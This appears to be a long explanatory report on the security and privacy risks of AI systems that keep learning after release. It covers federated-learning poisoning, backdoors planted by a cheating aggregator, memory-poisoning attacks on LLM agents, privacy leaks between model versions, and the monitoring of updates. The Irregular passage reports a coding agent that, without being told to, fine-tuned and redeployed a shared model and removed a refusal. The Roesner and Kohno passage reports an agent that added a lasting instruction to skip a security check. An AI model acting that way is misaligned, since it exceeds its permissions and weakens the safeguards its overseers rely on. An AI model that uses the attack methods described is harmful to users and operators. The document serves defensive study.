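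A change of −59 is also easy to spot, so more careful attackers send plausible values. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that keep each number within the range of honest ones, and others that limit the whole update's distance from honest ones. Suppose eight honest hospitals send values between 0.8 and 1.2, averaging 1.0, and two hostile ones both send 0.8. No single value looks suspicious, but the average falls to 0.96. Small shifts like this in millions of weights, repeated every round, could do serious damage.

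Some defences try to identify hostile participants and exclude them before averaging the updates. *FLAegis* (2025) does this, then combines the remaining updates in a way that further weakens any hostile influence. But in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), the attacker tests the shared model after each round to estimate how much of its contribution got through, then adapts. Aggregation methods designed to resist poisoning remained vulnerable to this attack.

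Like filters on user feedback, these defences can exclude honest participants. The only children's hospital among the 200 would probably send unusual updates because children's normal heart rates differ from adults'. If a filter rejected those updates, the shared alarm would learn less about children, and the vendor might mistake the hospital for an attacker.

### When privacy hides the updates

Weight changes can reveal something about the records that produced them, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of all the changes to the server. In a simplified version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number. One hospital adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

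Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 40, and C's is poisoned. A and B share the secret number 15, B and C share 8, and A and C share 60. The hospitals send these masked values:

- A sends 2 + 15 + 60 = 77.
- B sends 3 − 15 + 8 = −4.
- C sends 40 − 8 − 60 = −28.

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is still 45. But the server can't tell that C's update was unusual, and a defence that compares individual updates won't work. Poisoned updates still affect the total exactly as they would without the masks.

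*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) tries to avoid this conflict by judging only the combined model. The server sends it to selected participants, which test it on their own data and report the error. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputation of every participant that trained in the previous round, then chooses those with the highest reputations to train next. This works with secure aggregation because the server never needs an individual update. But the average error may hardly change if an attack affects only one rare pattern, such as the one from the loose sensor. Hostile participants might also misreport the error.

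The hospitals also have to trust the server. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lists ways a dishonest server could corrupt the result, such as giving some participants extra weight or dropping honest updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates but doesn't prevent this. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) explains that the server can still alter the final model, and studies one that plants hidden behaviour in a shared question-answering model. Stronger protocols let participants verify that the server combined their updates correctly, but they still require a lot of computing resources for models with billions of weights.

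An assessor of a federated system therefore has to examine both the participants and the server. If neither the vendor nor the assessor can see individual updates, they have to rely heavily on testing each combined model before it goes back to the hospitals.

### How attackers plant memories

Much of the early research on poisoning agents' memories assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly or log in as the user, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). But attackers can also put misleading content in a web page or document and wait for the agent to read it. The user may never see the passage the agent stores.

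*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a memory poisoning attack into three steps. The agent must store the misleading information, retrieve it for a later request, and let it change an answer or action. Each step gives the operator a chance to stop the attack. A test that covers only one step can mislead, because an agent may, for example, store many false memories but rarely retrieve them.

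*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured success across all three steps. Attacks meant to change what a model wrote succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time when the later request was closely related to the attacker's goal, and at most 1% of the time otherwise. For attacks meant to change an agent's actions, the rates were 3.0% to 66.0% and at most 5%. A poisoned memory about software libraries would therefore seldom affect a request for a recipe, and an assessor asking general questions would seldom find it.

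The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The attacks planted the intended memory 24 times with ChatGPT-5.4, 24 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 times with Kimi K2.6. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in earlier tests, the results show that real products could store such memories, but not how often an ordinary attempt would work. The tests date from May 2026, and newer models may respond differently.

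*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. They completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly when their memory was clean, but poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. High accuracy on clean tasks therefore did not show that an agent could resist poisoning. Memories from tools or other agents did more damage than memories from the user's own messages, so an operator that screens only what users type would miss the more dangerous sources.

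Some of the attacks worked only when several poisoned records, each plausible by itself, appeared together. A reviewer who reads records one at a time could reasonably approve all of them. The assessor also needs to test how the agent responds to the combinations of records that its search software is likely to return.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving information readily helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Storing and retrieving less would reduce those opportunities but make the memory less useful. Existing defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input covered memory poisoning only partly.

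### Deleting a memory and correcting weights

An operator can delete a poisoned memory, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that operators cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. One bad example may have slightly changed millions of weights that the model also uses for other purposes, so there is no single item to delete.

Deleting a memory planted by an attacker can be difficult. Agents often summarise or rewrite information before storing it, so a search for the attacker's original words may find nothing. Other agents may also have copied the memory or drawn conclusions from it. The operator therefore needs records of where each memory came from and what agents later derived from it.

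An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), shows why removing the source of poisoned data may not be enough. The two researchers poisoned the test tasks of an agent that rewrites its own instructions by using websites with self-signed certificates, which an ordinary security check rejects. In response, the agent added a lasting instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

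That instruction was written in words, so an operator who noticed it could delete it. But if the operator had already trained the model on the resulting code, deleting the instruction would not be enough. An assessor should therefore check whether anything in memory can later become training data.

### An approved update in a hospital chain

Problems can also spread between products even when every vendor does its job properly. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. A risk score estimates each patient's chance of death or major complications within 30 days. An anaesthesia adviser suggests doses and is more cautious with high-risk patients. A ward alarm has tighter thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for everyone else, to avoid tiring nurses with false alarms. A bed manager uses the alarm's estimates to help decide who needs intensive care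 and who can go home.

The vendor of the risk score then retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's change plan covers this update, so it probably needs no new assessment under EU law. But the anaesthesia adviser and the ward alarm now receive scores that differ from the ones their vendors used in testing.

Suppose the hospital counts anyone with a risk above 10% as high-risk. The old version gave 100 elderly patients a risk of 12%, and the new one correctly gives them 8%. They move into the low-risk group, where the alarm uses looser thresholds. Suppose eight of them deteriorate, and the alarm gives early warning in 95% of cases with the tight thresholds and 70% with the loose ones. It will now miss an average of 2.4 of the eight, up from 0.4. The anaesthesia adviser will also give less cautious advice for all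 100.

Assessing each system separately would miss this. The risk score's own tests show an improvement. The alarm has no new version, so nobody has an obvious reason to test it again. Even if its vendor repeated the original tests, the results would be the same, because the test data contains risk scores from the old version. An alarm that learns from dismissals couldn't correct the problem either, since nurses can't dismiss an alarm that never sounded.

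The hospital is best placed to notice because it runs all four systems. Before switching, it could run the new risk score alongside the old one for a month, count how many patients change groups, and feed the new scores to a test copy of the alarm. The alarm's vendor could also add a warning that appears when the share of high-risk patients moves outside the range the vendor tested.

Both steps depend on the vendors and the hospital telling each other about changes. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible for the combined system, and finds that the AI Act contains little about how companies in such a chain should notify one another.

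### Drawing the data-flow map

To find these dependencies, an assessor needs a map of how data moves through the whole system. Guidance on the security of medical devices is a useful model, though its authors wrote it for connected devices in general. The current edition is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced one from June 2025. An earlier edition explains how the FDA wants manufacturers to describe a device through at least four "views":

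- The global system view covers the device and everything connected to it, including hospital networks and cloud services.
- The multi-patient harm view covers how an attack could affect many patients at once.
- The updatability and patchability view follows an update from the manufacturer's server to the device, including any equipment on the way that the manufacturer doesn't control.
- Security use case views cover functions, such as delivering treatment, where a security failure could make the device unsafe or ineffective.

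For a device that learns, the assessor should consider the second and third views together, because data from one patient's bedside can change the alarm at every other bedside through the normal update process, without anybody breaking in.

The map should mark each trust boundary, which is a point where data passes from a party the operator doesn't control into a part of the system it relies on. For the ward alarm, the main entries might be these:

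| Part of the map | Example | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Bedside monitors, patient records, the risk score, nurses' dismissals | Who can change the data, and could the alarm have influenced it? |
| Trust boundaries | From the hospital to the alarm's vendor; from the risk score to the alarm | How does the receiver check who sent the data and whether anyone altered it? |
| Training store | The vendor's database of alarms and dismissals | Who can add or delete records, and does each record show its source? |
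| Update channel | From the training program through testing to the monitors | Who can release a version, and which wards get it first? |
| Reviewers | The vendor's engineers and the hospital's clinicians | What do they see before a release, and can they stop it? |

The earlier FDA edition calls for enough detail that an engineer can follow data, code and commands between any two parts of the system, including by indirect routes. The manufacturer should state what each route carries, how the two ends prove their identity, and what happens if a connection fails during a transfer. The manufacturer should also assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or repeat messages. In a learning system, an attacker who repeats one genuine dismissal 100 times could make it look like strong evidence.

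Digital signatures and serial numbers can prevent that kind of repetition, but they would not stop the genuine yet misleading dismissals caused by the loose sensor. The assessor therefore also needs to find out who would compare the dismissals with what happened to the patients.

The distinction between data and code is less useful here than in ordinary software, because a dismissal stored in the vendor's database helps determine what the alarm does once the vendor trains on it. The route it takes therefore deserves protection similar to that of a software update.

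Assessors can test the map by following a single bad record along it. If the loose sensor's record can get from one ward to 200 hospitals without anyone who could recognise the problem seeing it, the vendor needs another check. The hospital has to update the map whenever it connects a new system, because the change in the risk score also changed the ward alarm's risks.

### Keeping training systems away from machinery

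A map may also show connections that nobody needs. These are especially dangerous in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance recommends sending the AI system only the data it needs, without giving it a permanent connection into the control network.

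Suppose a water company uses AI to predict when its pumps will fail. The control network sends pump temperatures to a separate staging server, which logs each transfer, and the AI system reads them there. The company could use equipment that lets data travel only out of the control network, or an intermediary, called a broker, that passes on selected readings. Either way, someone who breaks into the AI system should not be able to use its data connection to reach the pumps.

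This protects the pumps better than it protects the model. False readings from a faulty or hacked sensor travel outwards as easily as true ones. Collecting the readings in one place also creates a target. CISA warns that attackers could use the readings to plan more precise damage. Federated learning would avoid collecting them centrally, but it would make it harder for the company to inspect the training data.

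If a model that keeps learning runs inside the control network, each new version has to be brought into that network, and an automatic update would give anyone who controls the training a way in. The guidance recommends testing AI systems on separate equipment before they go into production and recording a known good state to restore if something goes wrong. Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

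The water company could have an engineer approve and install each new version after these tests. That would rule out updates every five hours, but pumps wear out over months, so the company would probably lose little. The delay would do more harm to a system that becomes outdated quickly, such as a fraud detector.

CISA also recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and any others that rely on them. In the hospital, the inventory would show that the anaesthesia adviser and ward alarm rely on the risk score, so staff would know to test both before accepting the update.

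### A fixed core with a part that learns

An operator can also reduce what an assessor must examine by freezing most of the system and letting only a restricted part learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating "stable" components, which hold safety behaviours, from "plastic" ones, which learn. This is difficult in a neural network because different behaviours share the same weights. Even if the operator freezes those weights and trains only an adapter, the adapter can change what the whole model does.

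*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps the released file recoverable while the model learns. It works on compressed models that store each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. If three neighbouring codes stand for 0, 0.1 and 0.2, any original weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1, and the file doesn't record where in that range it was. The method stores new information by moving the weight within this range, or "cell", and saves the change in a separate file. Rounding the new weight gives back the released code.

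The main version of the method calculates each weight as

new weight = released weight + *M* × tanh(*x*),

where *M* is the distance to the nearer end of the permitted range and training adjusts *x*. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can't leave the range whatever value *x* takes. In the example, a small safety margin makes *M* equal to 0.049. If *x* is 2, the new weight is about 0.147, which still rounds to 0.1.

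The researchers prove that rounding recovers the released codes if the scales stay fixed and the computer stores the new weights precisely enough. They also checked after every run, and the codes matched in all but two long sequences. In each of those two, one weight out of 1.4 billion had left its cell.

The proof covers the file but not the model's behaviour, and the paper states that the released model's test results do not carry over to the updated one. In one experiment, the researchers took an update that had gone badly wrong during training and moved every weight back inside its cell. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was still about 2.1 million, while a working model in another test scored below 30. Small changes to billions of weights can therefore ruin a model even when each change stays within its limit.

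With this method, published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models learned 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. Later updates tended to overwrite earlier ones, but rehearsal, which mixes old material into each new update, raised the share of the first batch retained after five more updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. General ability declined. After a full cycle of six batches, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, had fallen by 13.7 points, and scores on three other tests had fallen by 3.0 to 4.7 points. An assessor who checked only that the released file was intact would have missed this decline.

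The room for learning also runs out. In the smaller models, each update left 78% to 85% of the remaining room. At 80%, only about a third would be left after five updates. The developer can restore the room by rounding the current weights to create a new release. This changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes, so an assessor should treat the result as a new version. Across five such releases, the rounding itself lowered scores on general tests by an average of 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the cycle can continue indefinitely, and they haven't shown how to run the updated model as efficiently as the compressed original.

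Keeping the update in a separate file makes it easy to withdraw, because discarding the file restores the released model exactly. An ordinary adapter has the same advantage if the operator keeps it separate. The cells seem to have the further benefit of limiting damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text. In all 16 completed runs where the researchers made the comparison, moving an adapter's changes back inside the cells reduced this damage.

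The method does not defend against poisoning. The researchers chose facts they had verified, but the mathematics does not depend on the facts being true, so the cells could presumably store an attacker's claims just as well. Using the cells to change a model's behaviour, rather than its knowledge, is still only a possibility.

A limit on what the learning part can do is often easier to assess than a limit on how far each weight can move. The ward alarm could keep its weights fixed and use each hospital's feedback only to set the blood-oxygen level at which it sounds, from 88% to 92% in steps of one percentage point. An assessor could test all five settings for each risk group in advance, instead of testing 2,400 new models a year. The loose sensor could then lower the threshold to 88% at worst, but the alarm could never learn to recognise a new combination of warning signs.

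## What successive versions reveal about the people who supplied the data

After each update, outsiders can send the same input to the old and new versions of a system and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the data added between versions is a likely reason. Ordinary updates can therefore reveal information about the users who supplied that data.

Suppose a programmer pastes a note containing the sentence "Priya Nair will leave Halden Foods in May" into a coding assistant. Anyone who can see the assistant's output probabilities can calculate how likely it is to produce that sentence. The probability is one in ten trillion at checkpoint A and one in ten billion at the later checkpoint B. B's probability means little by itself, because almost any particular sentence is improbable. But the thousandfold rise suggests that somebody supplied the sentence between A and B, especially if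 the probabilities of similar sentences about other people hardly changed.

Frequent updates reveal more about who supplied the data. If the assistant updates every five hours, the attacker also learns roughly when the sentence arrived, which narrows down who could have written it.

### Early experiments with two versions

In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) attacked small classifiers of handwritten digits, places in New York or photos of objects. They updated each classifier with one new example and compared its outputs on the same 100 inputs before and after. To interpret the differences, they built a similar classifier, made 10,000 separate updates to it with known examples, and trained another network to infer the example behind each change in outputs.

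This network identified the new example's category 97% of the time for places, 96% for objects and 68% for digits, compared with about 29%, 10% and 10% for guessing. The network could also produce a rough copy of the example. For objects and places, the copy's error was about half that of an example picked at random from the correct category.

The attack was much weaker when an update contained 100 examples. For object photos, the network named the most common category in the update 29% of the time, about three times as often as guessing would, and its reconstructed photos were blurry. The attacker also knew helpful details, such as the number of new examples. The experiment showed that changes in output can leak training data, but a chatbot update based on millions of conversations is much harder to attack.

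Language models can leak exact phrases. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues studied small models that predict the next word, like those in phone keyboards. To score a phrase, they subtracted the old model's probability for each word from the new model's, then added up the differences. Their search program built up high-scoring phrases one word at a time, so an attacker didn't have to guess a whole phrase first.

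In one test, researchers trained a model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics added. A search that compared the two models, starting from the word "Turkey", returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. That phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the new model alone did not return it among the top 10,000 results.

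Phrases with rarer words were easier to find. When the researchers added five copies of an invented phrase to 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, a phrase made of rare words scored 2.83, while one that mixed rare and common words scored 0.23. People with unusual names or rare illnesses may therefore be more exposed.

Comparing versions can also reveal data that was removed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data. If the company retrains its model without the data, anyone who still has the old version can look for phrases that the new one is less likely to produce. Deleting someone's data can therefore help an attacker find it, which is another problem for methods of removing learned data from a model.

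### Fine-tuned models and adapters

An attacker doesn't always need two releases from the same provider. Many companies fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and an attacker can use the public model as the "before" version.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used this comparison for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in the training data. Their method looks only at the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If the model trained on the text, the correct token has usually become more likely even there. The score is

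EZ = *P*/*N*,

where *P* is the total of all increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities at those places and *N* is the total of all decreases. If the increases add up to 2.0 and the decreases to 0.4, the score is 5. A text the model has never seen should score lower, because its increases and decreases are more evenly balanced.

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts, the method detected 66.3% of the Wikipedia texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The best earlier method detected 17.5%. But an attacker who checked 10,000 texts, 100 of them from the training data, would flag about 66 correctly and 99 wrongly. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the method detected 14.0%, which would give the attacker about 14 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. A flag at that threshold would be enough to raise a suspicion about one person, but it would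 be far from proof.

Adapters leaked much less than full fine-tuning. The table shows detection rates for news articles when the method wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts.

| Model | All weights trained | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

With the adapter, the attack on GPT-2 did barely better than chance, but the adapter protected the larger models less. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried 15 attacks on nine models with adapters and also found leaks. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on medical questions, one attack scored a random training example higher than a random unseen one 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing with the public model consistently made the attacks stronger.

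These attacks need more access than an ordinary chatbot user has. Ilić and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the probability of every token in a chosen text, while Ran and colleagues assume that the attacker has downloaded the model and adapter. Both teams also used small training sets. Ilić and colleagues trained on each of 10,000 short texts three times, and this repetition strengthens memorisation. An adapter trained on one company's conversations could resemble these experiments, but a shared model trained once on each of millions of conversations probably memorises much less of any one of them.

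A private adapter can still leak its training data within the company that uses it. If the company trains it on the personnel department's emails, other employees may be able to recover parts of those emails by comparing the adapted model with the public one.

Later training can also expose personal information from older data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studies attackers who fine-tune a model to recover personal information that it no longer readily reveals. They need no real personal data, because they make the training examples from the model's own output. The paper also cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's protection of private information. A provider should therefore test each update for leaks of old data as well as new.

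### How a federated update reveals a record

Federated learning keeps patients' records inside each hospital, but the weight changes that hospitals send out can reveal those records. In the simplest case, anyone who sees the changes can recover a record exactly.

Suppose an alarm calculates risk by multiplying a patient's heart rate by one weight and blood oxygen by another, then adding a third number, called the bias. A hospital takes one training step on one patient. With the usual training method, the bias changes by an amount that depends on the model's error, and each weight changes by that amount multiplied by the corresponding reading. If the bias changes by 0.0004 and the weights by 0.048 and 0.034, dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives the patient's heart rate, 120 (0.048/0.0004), and oxygen level, 85% (0.034/0.0004).

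A second patient makes this harder. If that patient has readings of 80 and 97 and adds 0.0001 to the bias, the same division gives 112 and 87.4, which match neither patient. But a large network has many units that combine the patients in different proportions, so an attacker may still be able to separate a few records.

The risk is greatest when the attacker can see one hospital's update and that hospital trained on very few records for only one step. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server by showing it only their total. It offers little protection if only two hospitals take part, because each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. With 200 hospitals, the total mixes so many records that picking out one is much harder.

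### Agents that retrained their own model

Sometimes a model repeats what it has learned, so an attacker doesn't need to compare versions. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from the AI security company Irregular, describes how routine software maintenance could cause such a leak. Irregular used one model both to run an application and to power the coding agent that maintained it. The application translated plain English into an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong.

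Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. It had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, but nobody had told it to train or replace anything.

Irregular showed that the retrained model could pick up sensitive information and repeat it later, even when it could no longer read the source material. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every application and agent that used the shared model. Access permissions can limit who reads a file, but everyone who can query the model can potentially get information stored in its shared weights.

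Irregular built this environment, so the experiments don't show how often such leaks happen in real companies. Agents were less likely to retrain the model when there was a clear way to fix the application instead, and they did not reliably complete the whole update. But capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model, and separately controlling who evaluates and approves the result. The simplest precaution is to give write access to the weights only to agents that need it.

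### Larger batches, fewer releases and removing secrets

Including more people's data in each update makes it harder to tell who supplied a leaked phrase, but it may not hide the phrase itself. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added harmless new text, in amounts up to the size of the original training set. When they retrained the model from scratch, the score of one invented phrase stayed at about 3.03. The extra text presumably did little to contradict the phrase, much as honest ratings on other subjects do little to dilute poisoned ones.

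Releasing fewer versions worked better. When the researchers trained the model on the phrase and then on other text before releasing it, the score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. However, a provider that skips releases also delays its repairs. Withdrawing old versions helps less, because an attacker may already have copied the model or saved its outputs.

A provider can also show users only the few most likely next words instead of the full list of probabilities. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that this reduced leakage without making the model's output less useful. But outside auditors may need the full list to see what an update changed, so the provider would have to give them separate access.

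Removing passwords, names and account numbers before training is sensible, but it can miss information that identifies someone indirectly. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites attacks that reconstructed removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy. Deleting a surgeon's name, for example, does little to hide her identity if the text still says she is the only heart surgeon in a small town. Stricter removal would also discard details that make the feedback useful, such as the line of code that caused an error.

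### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let *F* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *O*,

Pr[*F*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*F*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε sets the limit, and δ is a small extra allowance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including a record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. If ε is 5 instead, it can make a result up to 148 times as likely. To meet the limit, the training program caps each record's effect on the weights and then adds random noise in proportion to the cap.

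The noise can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, a small model predicted the next word correctly about 23% of the time with ordinary training, but only 11.9% of the time when ε was 5. An invented phrase's score fell from 3.94 to almost zero, but by then the model was mostly predicting very common words. Raising ε to 111 improved accuracy only to 13.3%. That setting still blocked the attack, although a limit of e^111 guarantees practically no privacy.

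Differential privacy may harm larger modern models less, but it still makes them less useful. When Ran and colleagues tested defences for adapters, differential privacy did not both reduce the risk and keep the model useful. Two simpler measures did: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers untrained. Neither measure is guaranteed to withstand a better attack.

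Privacy loss also adds up when successive updates use the same person's data. A system that updates every five hours makes 144 updates in 30 days. If each update has an ε of 0.1 and uses one record from the same programmer, the ε values sum to 14.4, which allows some results to be about 1.8 million times more likely than without that programmer's records. A standard, tighter calculation gives a total of about 7.3 if δ is one in 100,000, which still allows a factor of more than 1,000. Someone whose data goes into only one update has a total ε of 0.1.

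The provider also has to decide whether to protect each record or each person. If one programmer supplies 50 messages to an update and each has an ε of 0.1, the programmer's guarantee weakens to an ε of 5. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that if everything in an update were protected, the new model could not be much better than the old one, which would defeat the update's purpose.

The cap on each record also limits the effect of a single poisoned rating. But it limits honest feedback too, so the noise could hide a lone expert's warning about an obscure library, even if the model still learns a correction that thousands of people make.

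### The logs that security needs

To trace poisoned feedback, a provider needs to know who sent what, when, and which version learned from it. A log of this information is a more attractive target than the model, because a thief could read the conversations directly.

The GDPR limits such logs. A company must have a specific purpose for collecting personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. It must also collect no more than it needs and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Security can be a legitimate purpose, but that doesn't automatically allow the company to train on its security logs or keep them indefinitely.

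Slow attacks make it hard to decide how long providers need to keep logs. If attackers spread their ratings over six months and the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, most of the evidence will be gone by the time anyone notices. Keeping everything for a year would preserve the evidence, but the provider would also be storing a year of honest users' code and conversations. Unlinking feedback from user IDs, as Anthropic does before using it, protects users but can make it harder to see that 100 ratings came from the same few accounts.

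A provider could delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep a record of the coded account number, date, subject and rating for a year. It could store the key to the account codes separately and let only a few investigators use it. After the text was deleted, the investigators could still find a group of accounts that kept promoting the same library, but they couldn't read what the users had written. The record would still count as personal data for the provider, which could use the key to identify people.

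Erasure requests create a similar conflict, since an attacker could ask the provider to delete the evidence. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data needed in legal claims, but the provider would have to justify relying on one. Pu and colleagues warn that a system that revises its own improvement process might also change the rules on access or data retention, so the operator would have to reassess whether the existing protections still work.

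## Can a harmful update be detected in time and undone?

A year of logs helps only if someone notices that an update caused harm. Suppose a coding assistant updates every five hours, and the latest version has started recommending the attackers' insecure library. The operator can look for the problem in four places.

| What the operator compares with earlier versions or periods | What might reveal the problem | Why it might not |
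|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | A jump in approvals of the library | A slow rise looks like growing popularity |
| Answers to fixed tests | A test that calls for a library of that type | General coding tests may never call for one |
| Outcomes in use | Break-ins at customers' websites | They may take months, and customers may not report them |
| The update itself | An unusually large change in the weights | A small change may be enough |

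Incoming data gives the quickest warning, because the operator doesn't have to wait for outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and articles, explains that operators often don't know the correct answers while a system is running, so they use drift in its inputs or predictions as a rough guide to its accuracy.

Checking for drift in the input data can raise false alarms and miss real problems. If many programmers start writing requests in Portuguese, the data changes a lot, but the assistant may work just as well as before. When researchers discover a serious flaw in a popular library, programmers may keep making the same requests even though the right answer has changed.

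### Outcomes that arrive late, or that the system changes

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of a blood test for cancer. Its maker, GRAIL, was checking the test's predictions against diagnoses that doctors made within 30 months. A system that updated every five hours would go through about 4,400 versions in that time.

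The test result also affects the diagnosis. A patient with a positive result will probably get more scans, so doctors may find a cancer years earlier than they otherwise would have. The maker may therefore never learn what would have happened without the test.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that an operator has to define what it is monitoring in terms of cause and effect. For example, a hospital using a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days might want to know how accurately the model predicts who would return under ordinary care, or whether using the model keeps patients out of hospital. A fall in readmissions would suggest that using the model helps, but could also make its predictions look inaccurate.

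A hospital can check predictions about ordinary care by looking only at patients who received it, though most of them will be patients the model rated low-risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this method can still work if the hospital compares untreated patients who had the same predicted risk. It also requires either that doctors' decisions depend on no other factor that affects the outcome, or that any resulting bias stays constant over time.

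Their method uses a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small discrepancies until their total is too large to be chance. Suppose a model predicts ten complications a week among untreated patients, and the hospital sees 12. One week like this means little, because the number typically varies by about three. If the pattern continues for 20 weeks, there will be 40 extra complications, and chance would typically account for only about 14. The researchers' version also allows for changes in the model and in doctors' behaviour, and sets its alarm level by simulating what the chart would look like if accuracy had not changed.

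Doctors who trust a model too much can delay the alarm. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of complications, but the true risk has fallen to 30%. If doctors treat 95 of them, the hospital can check the prediction only on the five untreated patients, and would expect 1.5 complications instead of the predicted three. If doctors treat half, it would expect 15 instead of the predicted 30 among the other 50, which is hard to miss. In the researchers' simulations, over-trust caused long delays when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but had little effect when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

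Retraining can delay the alarm too. After a large change in the simulated data, the median alarm came 80 patients later for a retrained model than for a frozen one. After a smaller change, the alarm sounded less than half the time, often because retraining had already corrected the model. So if no alarm sounds, the model may have recovered, or the evidence may still be building up.

The researchers also tried the method on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. With a frozen model, the alarm went off in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the problem had begun in May. With a model retrained after every ten patients, there was no alarm, but monitoring of that model began only in October 2020, so the two results don't cover the same period. The retrained model also needed separate patients for training and monitoring, split 40%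 to 60%. Reserving data for monitoring makes a model learn more slowly.

### Small groups behind a good average

An update can harm a small group while overall results improve, and this can be missed even when outcomes are prompt and accurate. Suppose an update raises an assistant's rate of correct answers from 90% to 91%. If 2% of users write in Welsh, the rate for them could have fallen from 90% to 60% while everyone else's rose to 91.6%. A test of 1,000 typical questions would include about 20 in Welsh, and the number of those answered correctly would fall from 18 to 12, which nobody would notice without looking at those 20 separately.

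The operator could write 500 questions in Welsh and 500 for every other group it can identify. But more tests mean more false alarms, especially when updates are frequent.

### What 1,750 updates a year do to a test

A five-hour update cycle like Cursor's would produce about 1,750 versions to test each year. A test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates would raise about 88 false alarms a year, or about one every four days.

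If 1% of the updates, about 18, are harmful and the test catches 80% of those, it will raise about 101 alarms a year, of which 14 are real, and miss three or four harmful updates. Engineers who find nothing wrong after six out of seven alarms may start to ignore them.

Running many tests makes false alarms much more common. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of harmless updates, or more than 1,100 a year, would fail at least one.

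The operator could repeat any failed test on new data and block the update only if it fails again. If the two results are independent, a single test's false alarms fall from about 88 a year to four, but the share of harmful updates caught also falls, from 80% to 64%. A stricter alarm level would also miss more harmful updates. The only way to reduce both false alarms and missed harmful updates is to collect more data for each test.

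### When the test becomes the target

New test data is expensive, particularly in medicine, so developers are tempted to reuse the old data. With each result they learn something about the quirks of that data, and later versions can score higher by fitting those quirks without working any better in use.

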